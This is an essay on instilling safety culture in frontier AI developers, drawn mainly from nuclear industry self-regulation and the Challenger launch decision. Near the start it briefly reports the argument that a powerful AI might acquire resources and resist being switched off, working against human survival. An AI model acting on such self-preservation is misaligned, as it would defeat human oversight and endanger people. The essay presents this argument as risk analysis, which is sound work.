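# Building concern for safety into the people who develop and promote superintelligent AI

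## What it means to build concern for safety into a field

Building concern for safety into a field means getting the people who work in it to see reducing its dangers as their own responsibility. In artificial intelligence (AI), those people are the researchers who design the systems, the executives who decide what to train and release, and the promoters who win money and public support for the technology. Most efforts to make AI safe focus on the systems or the laws that govern them, but a smaller number try to change what the builders want.

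The worry is greatest about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The companies nearest to it are frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models of their time. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able. A company can do a great deal of it without making progress on alignment, the task of making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) explains why this could be dangerous even if nobody builds a hostile machine. Acquiring resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a powerful system that is merely indifferent to human survival could end up working against it.

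Developers' concern for safety may matter even when rules bind them, because much of their work is beyond the reach of rules. They choose what to test for, how hard to look, and whether to mention an awkward result, and an inspector mostly sees what they chose. Sotala and Yampolskiy favour regulation, but they concede that it may fail if developers follow only the letter of the law while privately thinking the rules a nuisance and the fears overblown. Convincing governments might then not be enough, and the much larger group of people in the field would need convincing too. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. They draw this lesson from the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and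 the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### Safety culture and its levels

The nuclear industry calls this kind of concern "safety culture". The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its review of the Chernobyl accident and defined it five years later in *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4. *Safety Culture* defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, both of organisations and of the people in them, that make the safety of nuclear plants "an overriding priority" and give each safety problem as much attention as its importance calls for.

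"Overriding" means that safety comes before production targets and project schedules when they conflict. The group deliberately included structures as well as attitudes, but it thought good procedures were not enough if people carried them out mechanically. It also expected every organisation to read the definition and reply, "But this is what we do already", so the IAEA report adds questions about visible signs of concern for safety, which nobody can see directly. These include whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens.

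The IAEA's later definition of safety culture, quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), adds behaviours and institutions to the attitudes and organisations in the earlier one. The review describes how the agency visits nuclear sites to examine documents and procedures, and reports that some researchers argue for routinely auditing the safety culture of AI developers.

It helps to separate what an individual believes, what an organisation rewards and what a field treats as normal, because one may change without the others.

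INSAG-4 calls for individual workers to have a questioning attitude. Before starting a task, they should ask what can go wrong and what would follow if it did. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts the same idea in terms of motive, saying that members of a strong safety culture see safety as a key objective of their work rather than a constraint on it.

People soon lose that kind of belief if their employer pays them to ignore it. INSAG-4 therefore recommends that incentives at a plant depend on safety performance as well as output, and that managers consider people's attitudes to safety when hiring and promoting. It also warns managers against punishing errors in a way that teaches staff to hide them. A later IAEA (2002) report says that winning the workforce's commitment is as important as engineered safeguards and formal management systems.

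Kolt (2024) points out that nobody asks civil engineers to build "safe bridges" as a special task, because safety is already part of what building a bridge means. He says the field of AI has no such habit and that its prevailing culture is one of progress rather than caution. Still, *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that developers' shared ideas about which systems are ethical to build already constrain what AI companies make, though norms alone cannot govern a complex society.

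An organisation's safety culture can fall far short of its field's. Aviation has a long-standing reputation for safety culture, yet *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes Boeing's culture as a breeding ground for irresponsible decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it suppressed many safety activities under business pressure and told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and pilots did not learn of the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

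Kroll and colleagues would object to any programme that only changed people's attitudes. They argue that accidents can happen even when everyone acts in good faith and every component works as designed, because safety depends on how the parts of a system interact. They also reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from the systems people actually use. By their standards, a researcher could worry a great deal about superintelligence and still be careless. But several of their own remedies are cultural, such as senior posts for safety staff and organisational rewards for "curmudgeons" who find fault, so their objection is to relying on individual attitudes alone.

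### Baum's two kinds of measure

Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) separates the technical challenge of inventing safe designs from the social challenge of getting developers to use them. Baum found little earlier research on the social challenge, so he took examples from better-studied subjects such as environmental protection.

Extrinsic measures act on developers from outside, whether or not they want to build safely. They can be constraints, such as a law that forbids a design, or incentives that make one design more rewarding than another. Such measures generally rest on the assumption that developers would otherwise choose badly, so somebody has to check compliance and punish breaches. Punishment is of limited use when a technology can cause a catastrophe, because no fine could make up for the damage and, in the extreme case,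 nobody would survive to pay or collect it.

Intrinsic measures try to make developers want to build safely. Baum lists several:

- **Norms.** A research community can come to expect its members to pursue beneficial designs. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports his suggestions for getting there, which include groups of AI researchers who openly promote safe AI and conferences with that agenda.
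- **Trusted messengers.** Developers are more likely to listen to a warning from someone they respect.
- **Framing.** The same request can be more or less appealing depending on how the speaker presents it.
- **Stigma.** A community can attach disapproval to AI that is not beneficial.

The last of these, shunning a colleague, is an external penalty that becomes intrinsic only if the colleague or others watching come to share the disapproval.

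Baum claims, more ambitiously, that intrinsic factors can decide whether extrinsic measures work at all, because people react to the rules that bind them. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs are rarely enforced but generally succeed, because most owners accept the point of the law. By contrast, some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burning, as a protest against government repression of free speech.

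A safety rule can also weaken the conscientiousness it relies on. Raymond Arnold, who writes about how organisations might develop AI carefully, heard from people who know biological laboratories about a rule that anyone who gets a substance on their hands must wash them for fifteen minutes. Staff have a fair idea of what they are handling and how dangerous it is, so they see the rule as the institution protecting itself from blame. They may then learn to ignore safety rules in general, including those that matter.

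This is anecdotal evidence, and Baum's own illustrations are an everyday observation and a conjecture. None of these examples involves a company in a race. An AI company that holds back a model may lose a market, which is a much larger sacrifice than the minute a dog owner gives up to obey the law. The mechanism is believable, but the examples don't show how strong it is. Baum also claims less than some summaries of him suggest. He calls intrinsic measures "at least as important" as extrinsic ones, while the *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes him as arguing that they are more likely to be effective.

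### Persuasion among the other responses

Persuading the people who build AI is a small part of the wider debate about catastrophic risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of domains. They sorted the proposals into three groups: external constraints on the system, such as confining it; internal design, such as having it learn human values; and societal measures. The societal proposals range from doing nothing to giving up AGI research altogether. Others between these extremes include regulating the research, integrating AGIs into legal and economic life, and enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up.

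Proposals for regulation include review boards like those that oversee medical research, public money for safety work, international treaties, and even mass surveillance. Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation in general, largely because they regard an arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes, but they leave open which form would work best. Nearly all of these proposals are extrinsic in Baum's sense. Developers' attitudes figure in them mainly as a condition that regulation has to meet.

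Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also gives reasons to doubt that persuasion can achieve much. They write that society knows of no method that reliably instils chosen values in human minds, despite a long history of trying. Most cult members eventually leave, and large-scale social engineering meets resistance even under dictatorships. Sotala and Yampolskiy are discussing whether machines could absorb human values from society, but the point applies just as well to engineers. They also acknowledge that people do adopt values they are already disposed towards, which partly answers the doubt. Few engineers want to cause a disaster, so an intrinsic measure may only have to connect a value they hold with a danger they have not taken seriously, which is easier than giving them new values.

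The number of developers is a harder problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that nearly all AGIs must be safe, or something must stop the rest from doing serious harm. A movement that won over nine in ten companies could therefore still fail because of the tenth. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite the argument that each additional developer makes risk-taking more likely, because each can reason that if it does not take a given risk, someone else will do so first.

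### Why AI may be a hard case

In a 2023 paper on AI, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites, David Manheim argues that safety culture matters because other safety measures depend on it. Audits and standards help people who care about safety to act on that concern, but they turn into box-ticking when people don't care, much as car makers have cheated on emissions tests. Norms also make it easier to notice and discourage bad actors.

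Manheim gives more specific reasons to expect difficulty. A safety culture usually needs agreement about what the risks are, and AI researchers do not agree. People pay attention to dangers they meet often or that could hurt them personally, while most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall on someone else. Other industries maintain their safety habits with checklists and drills aimed at present hazards, but few AI risks can be rehearsed this way. AI also inherited its habits from academic computer scientists, who value openness and seldom consider harm from their own work, and from start-ups, which value speed. Cultures are hard to change once formed, and Manheim sees companies hiring few people who care about safety culture.

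The idea that daily exposure to danger keeps people careful looks weaker than the other reasons, because familiarity may dull concern as easily as it sharpens it. In one second-hand account of a high-containment laboratory that handled the virus that causes COVID-19, staff had about a month of safety training and an exam before they could enter. They still put off replacing filters and batteries in their protective suits when the indicators showed it was time, because nothing bad had happened so far and they had relaxed.

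Manheim's suggestions include systematic risk analysis, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and real commitment from industry leaders. He expects audits to be most useful once a safety culture has formed, but they could make a lack of safety common knowledge even before then.

Arnold, also writing in 2023, starts with a company whose leaders already take the danger seriously, which is the outcome Manheim hopes for. He considers a plan, favoured in some version by several AI companies, to use today's systems to help align slightly stronger ones, and then repeat the process. At each step somebody has to ask whether the next system is safe to run, and the company has to be genuinely ready to stop for as long as the answer is unclear. He thinks that without that readiness, the plan amounts to building AGI and causing a catastrophe.

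It is hard for an organisation to stop. Slow work is annoying, and employees who doubt the danger will look for ways round the procedures. The signs that it is time to pause may be subtle, and people easily miss them when noticing would mean abandoning a major plan. A pause also leaves capabilities researchers with nothing to do. They may fear for their jobs and press to restart, or resign and carry on the same work at a less careful company. Arnold compares the task to the work of "high reliability organisations", such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which run dangerous operations with very few failures. One American hospital group that set out to copy them reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years. Arnold is unsure how far to trust the figures, but he notes that some people in AI expect AGI in less time than that. He concludes that a company will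 not achieve this kind of reliability unless it makes it one of its top three priorities.

A reader replied to Arnold that he had the order of events wrong. In the reader's view, companies with a mature culture of responsibility nearly always have one because regulators forced it on them through fines and public embarrassment. That reverses Baum's emphasis, since regulation would produce the motive to act responsibly.

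These arguments lead to different predictions about attempts to make a field more careful. If Baum and Manheim are right, similar rules should work where builders accept their purpose and become mere paperwork elsewhere. If Arnold is right, even a company full of worried people will continue despite its own warning signs unless it prepared to stop before the pressure arrived. If his critic is right, concern that develops without a regulator should give way the first time acting on it is expensive.

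## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

American nuclear operators tried to change their own attitudes to safety while a regulator oversaw them, so their record helps to show how much concern for safety can achieve alone. They began after an accident on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Nobody was killed or injured, but the accident frightened the public, and President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to find the causes.

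The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) blamed people more than equipment. The commission thought the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. It found that years of operation without evident harm to the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe at length but had neglected combinations of small faults, which are more likely and which operators may have to handle themselves. Rules had multiplied until companies equated compliance with safety. The commission still wanted strict rules, but it also told the industry to "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations" and to police standards of its own.

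Some executives had already reached a similar view. The founders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that by April and May 1979 many people in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. INPO started work that December as a non-profit. The utilities pay for it, and their senior executives sit on its board.

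Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the Three Mile Island accident changed an industry in which each utility had operated on its own. The title comes from Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, by the economists Taylor and Wolak (2012), explains this shared risk. Because electricity can come from other sources, the public could decide after one bad accident to do without nuclear power altogether. The paper argues that banks lacked this reason to restrain each other before the 2008 financial crisis, because people regard finance as essential to the economy.

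The operators also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what a nuclear operator can owe after an accident, every reactor owner has to contribute if the damage exceeds the insurance on the plant that caused it. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total requirement at about $660 million. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO's inspectors to the government's, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realize they were insuring one another.

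The phrase "safety culture" came out of a far worse accident, the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. The IAEA's expert advisers at first mainly blamed the operators. By 1992 they had moved most of the blame to the reactor's design and widened their criticism of the culture. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes their finding that safety culture was deficient "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". The phrase might have applied only to careless control-room staff, but it now also covered the people who had designed and approved the reactor.

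### How INPO puts pressure on its members

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team had about 20 members. Roughly a third worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing up their findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. They watched crews deal with simulated problems and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. They avoided checklists because they did not want plants to work only to satisfy a list. INPO matched the industry's salaries so that it could hire people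 who knew as much as those they inspected.

The team then briefs the utility's chief executive with the managers present. INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of them and noticed that the inspectors had carefully softened their language, because chief executives were nervous that a blunt report might harm them. INPO responded by giving each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said this made discussions more candid. Other plants still receive the useful lessons, without the site's name.

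INPO also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president shows the chief executives everyone's grades in a private room. In 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had a 1, and only 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive, whom Taylor and Wolak quote from Rees's book, called this "management by embarrassment" and attributed its success to ego. The other executives may also lend staff to a struggling plant, since its problems could become theirs.

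A bad grade also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the industry owns jointly, reviews the grades at least once a year and charges well-rated sites less. According to the oil spill commission, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any utility that left INPO, though none had left.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the NRC does. The two organisations meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a site. Chief executives therefore know that if they ignore their peers for long enough, the NRC may intervene.

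It is unclear how much executives' desire for a good INPO rating reflects concern for safety. An executive may want a 1, the top rating, out of vanity or to get a lower insurance premium. In Baum's terms, these incentives are extrinsic, although most of them come from colleagues rather than the state. INPO may have led executives to care about safety by first making poor ratings embarrassing.

### The struggle over Peach Bottom

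Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the usual example of INPO's power. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO told the company's top executives in December 1984 that Peach Bottom was getting worse and that managers were unwilling to enforce standards. It returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then sent another letter about how defensive management had been. NRC officials were also concerned, and their chairman met the chief executive privately in November 1986. That autumn INPO improved the grade to a 4.

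On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who complained to management without result and then went to the NRC. When an INPO manager finally read the company's interview notes, he found claims that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Operators had also played video games and held paper-ball fights.

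The problems continued after the shutdown. At the company's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company submitted a plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. Pate warned the board's nuclear committee in August 1987 that nothing fundamental had changed. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another 5. At the meeting about a further INPO review in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was still raising problems when the company had just reorganised.

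In January 1988 Pate therefore wrote to the board instead of the executives. He said that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable, and that reshuffling the same managers would change little. He also asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders. The top managers soon took "early retirement" (the quotation marks are Taylor and Wolak's). Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant improved.

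The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to close Peach Bottom. Pate's chronology suggests that INPO deserves less credit for the shutdown and more for what followed. The commission also writes that an INPO rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5. Peer pressure failed to stop the dangerous plant while its executives were determined to resist. Six contractors and a regulator stopped it, and INPO then used the crisis to remove the people who had ignored its warnings.

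### How much safer the plants became

American reactors became much more reliable. The NRC's *Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) reports that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007. Over the same years, significant events, which include degraded safety equipment and shutdowns with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1. Ellis said in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) that a typical reactor's output had risen from about 63 per cent of its yearly maximum in the 1980s to about 91 per cent.

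Ellis also said that automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none. That slightly overstates the drop, since the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives 0.29 per reactor for that year. But the gains have lasted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) puts significant events at almost zero for more than 25 years, and the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* (2025) gives median output of about 91 per cent of capacity for 2022 to 2024.

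It is hard to establish how much of this INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, which leaves no plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also made major changes after 1979, placing at least two resident inspectors at each site, requiring plants to report serious events immediately and paying more attention to human performance. These reforms overlapped with INPO's early years, so the national figures cannot separate their effects from INPO's.

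Taylor and Wolak also suggest several economic explanations. Some states began rewarding owners for keeping plants running, as California did with Diablo Canyon in 1988. Ownership became more concentrated, and the number of companies operating plants fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012, which helped good practices spread. Many plants also began selling power at market prices.

From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to independent companies, and critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed at the sold reactors with how it changed at the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends common to all the plants, including any caused by INPO or the NRC.

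Hausman found that safety improved at the sold reactors, with fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers, although the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Output also rose. She thinks this is because a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of profit every day it is offline. Owners therefore have a reason to maintain their plants well and avoid long shutdowns.

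This means that self-interest can improve safety without people coming to care more about it. The sales cannot account for most of the national improvement, though, because the typical sale took place in 2001, and Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) gives an industry figure of almost 90 per cent for the fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns between 1980 and 1995. An earlier study that Taylor and Wolak cite found that the risk of unplanned outages fell fastest after Three Mile Island at the plants where it had been highest. INPO's focus on poor performers could explain this, but so could a tougher regulator, or the fact that the worst plants had the most room to improve.

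Hausman adds that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. Without one, an owner might lose more money by shutting down a reactor than by running it at some risk. Taylor and Wolak worry about this. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, while the price of electricity in Texas reached $3,000 during shortages in the summer of 2011. An owner might be tempted to keep a reactor of doubtful safety running through such a shortage.

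### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

None of these statistics directly measures the chance of a catastrophe. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was more than six inches thick, but at the cavity only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant. Staff had seen acid deposits and rust for years and had come to treat them as a routine nuisance. The reactor could run smoothly while its lid corroded, so a low count of automatic shutdowns did not reveal the damage.

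INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades by then, and the NRC did little better. Its staff had drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, because similar reactors had developed cracks, but the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had heavily influenced that decision. Here the wish to avoid an outage, which Hausman thinks encourages good maintenance, helped delay the inspection that found the damage.

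On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. An independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO had not prepared for this, and the regulators had not required it to. Years before the disaster, regulators had told operators that they need not plan for a long blackout, and had then asked the operators to write the justification.

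The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident blamed collusion between the plant's operator, the regulators and the government more than any individual's incompetence. The main regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the inquiry, thought that other people in the same posts might well have behaved the same way.

As in the United States, an accident at one Japanese utility could harm all the others. After the Fukushima accident, every reactor in the country was offline by May 2012. Evidently, companies that know an accident could ruin them all will still not correct each other if they share a habit of reassuring themselves that they are safe, and a regulator with the same habit will not correct them either.

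### Whether AI companies meet the same conditions

INPO worked with few operators, whose twenty-six chief executives could meet in one room, and there are even fewer leading frontier AI companies. But American utilities mostly served their own regions, so they had little reason to hide good practice from each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and their methods are valuable secrets. The oil spill commission saw a similar obstacle for oil drillers, who feared revealing proprietary technology and breaking competition law. An AI company would have to let its rivals' engineers spend two weeks inside its laboratories, or trust an outsider such as an embedded evaluator, who works inside a company with employee-like access.

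A small club also has to keep every company in its industry as a member, and INPO is now struggling to do that. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several new reactor companies have been reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to another said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of the newcomers come from Silicon Valley, and most have never built a reactor, so they have not seen what INPO membership can save them. It is easier to enter the AI industry, where a new company needs no reactor licence and can build on models that others have released. Even if the leading AI developers formed a strict club, a less careful developer could catch up outside it.

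AI companies hardly meet the condition of shared liability. No equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes one company pay for another's accident, and no jointly owned insurer can threaten to drop a company that refuses inspection. The companies do share a reputation to some extent, so a disaster at one might bring harsh rules for all, but it might also send that company's customers to its rivals. If businesses and governments come to regard AI as indispensable, AI companies will have reason to expect, as the banks did, that they will survive each other's mistakes. Lawmakers could change this by requiring AI companies to insure each other, which would be easier than convincing their executives that an accident at one company threatens them all.

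Visible accidents may be the hardest condition to meet. Three Mile Island was unusually useful because it terrified an industry without killing anyone. AI systems fail often, but so far no failure has made the leading companies fear for the survival of their whole industry. With superintelligence, the first accident to frighten everyone might also be one nobody could recover from. Companies would have to take warning from smaller incidents, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the automatic shutdown, which all reactor operators count in the same way. Companies can also dismiss warnings from elsewhere. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* (2012) describes a common reaction abroad to nuclear accidents: "we don't build our reactors that way". An AI company could easily say the same about a rival's model.

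A regulator that could close a plant backed all of this, and the United States has nothing comparable for AI. Even in nuclear power, the regulator can come to rely too much on the industry to police itself. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO had been giving Peach Bottom bad grades for more than a year before the NRC closed it.

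## NASA's two lost space shuttles

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching. They were worried about the part that did fail, for the reason it failed, and they told the NASA managers responsible for it.

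Thiokol built each booster in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. Pressure forces the joint open slightly at ignition, and the rubber has to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using cold rubber to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) reported bench tests that Thiokol had run the year before. At 100°F (38°C) a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

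### The evening before the launch

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the first ring in two of the joints between segments.

According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. He did so on a conference call that began at about 8:45 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, pointed out that NASA had flown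 24 times with no temperature limit for the joints and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He said the limit might delay the shuttle until April.

Somebody on the call also mentioned that soot had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, but he could not quantify his concern.

He could have found one in the flight records. Managers had looked only at flights with damaged seals, which showed no obvious link with temperature. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, a comparison neither NASA nor Thiokol had made. It found damage in the joints between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. A leak test might explain part of the difference. NASA had raised the test's pressure in early 1984, which blew more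 holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and all four cold flights came later. But the commission's flight-by-flight table shows the same pattern after the change, with damage on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warmer ones.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, Thompson with a sketch and Boisjoly with photographs, and each gave up when he saw that he was not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then decided to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favour of it. When Kilminster read out the new recommendation at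 about 11 p.m., a NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Normally a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the reversal until days later. It meant that the engineers' uncertainty, which would usually have been a reason to wait, counted in favor of launching. Nobody could have proved that the hardware wasn't ready. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

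Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, also did not report the argument outside Marshall. They telephoned the shuttle programme's manager late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his own level. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known. That is easy to say after a disaster, but he could not make that choice because Mulloy and Reinartz had not told him.

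### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA lost two shuttles in the 135 missions it flew.

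The engineers also disagreed with each other about the main engines. Marshall's engineers thought the engines would cause a failure about once in 300 flights, the manufacturer's engineers said once in 10,000, and NASA's managers again said once in 100,000.

Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated to keep government funding, or they may have believed it, in which case they were hardly communicating with their engineers.

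Feynman also found much better habits in the part of NASA that handled the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and when it found an error, staff traced how the mistake had arisen. He saw no gradual lowering of standards there, although managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. Because the software group worked for the same agency, pressure on NASA as a whole cannot fully explain what happened to the boosters.

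### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, 2025) that the commission's report had seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the original documents in the National Archives. She called what she found the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused disaster.

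The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. After more damage in February 1984, engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA took this as grounds to keep flying. Then, in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, leaving only the second ring to hold back the gas.

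Feynman objected to the reasoning as well as the result. Officials had noted that O-ring erosion on one flight was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the erosion to a crack that goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its builders designed the beam not to crack at all.

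Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), explains why each step looked sensible to the people taking it. The shuttle was a new design that NASA meant to reuse, so everyone expected some wear. Damage appeared on some flights and not on others, and engineers could usually find a local cause and correct it. If all the damage had appeared at once, they might have recognised it as a strong warning.

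Two wider influences then kept the belief in place. One was what Vaughan calls the culture of production, in which tight budgets and schedules, respect for procedure and trust in numbers made it seem proper to keep flying. The other was "structural secrecy", her term for the way an organisation's layers keep information from people who need it. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that mentioned low temperature, but NASA headquarters received one page on the subject, which did not mention temperature.

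The rival explanation is that managers knowingly gambled. NASA needed frequent flights because it depended on income from satellite launches. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan accepts that this pressure mattered, but she found that the managers had followed NASA's rules, and she calls the launch a mistake rather than misconduct. The commission disagreed about at least one of those rules, which required Marshall to tell the programme's senior managers about formal limits on launching.

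The conduct of the people who objected to the launch supports Vaughan's account. Boisjoly himself had a rationale for continuing to fly in normal temperatures. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after his company withdrew its objection. Yet seven weeks earlier he had asked NASA to mark the seal problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the commission he wrote it "because I was asked to do it".

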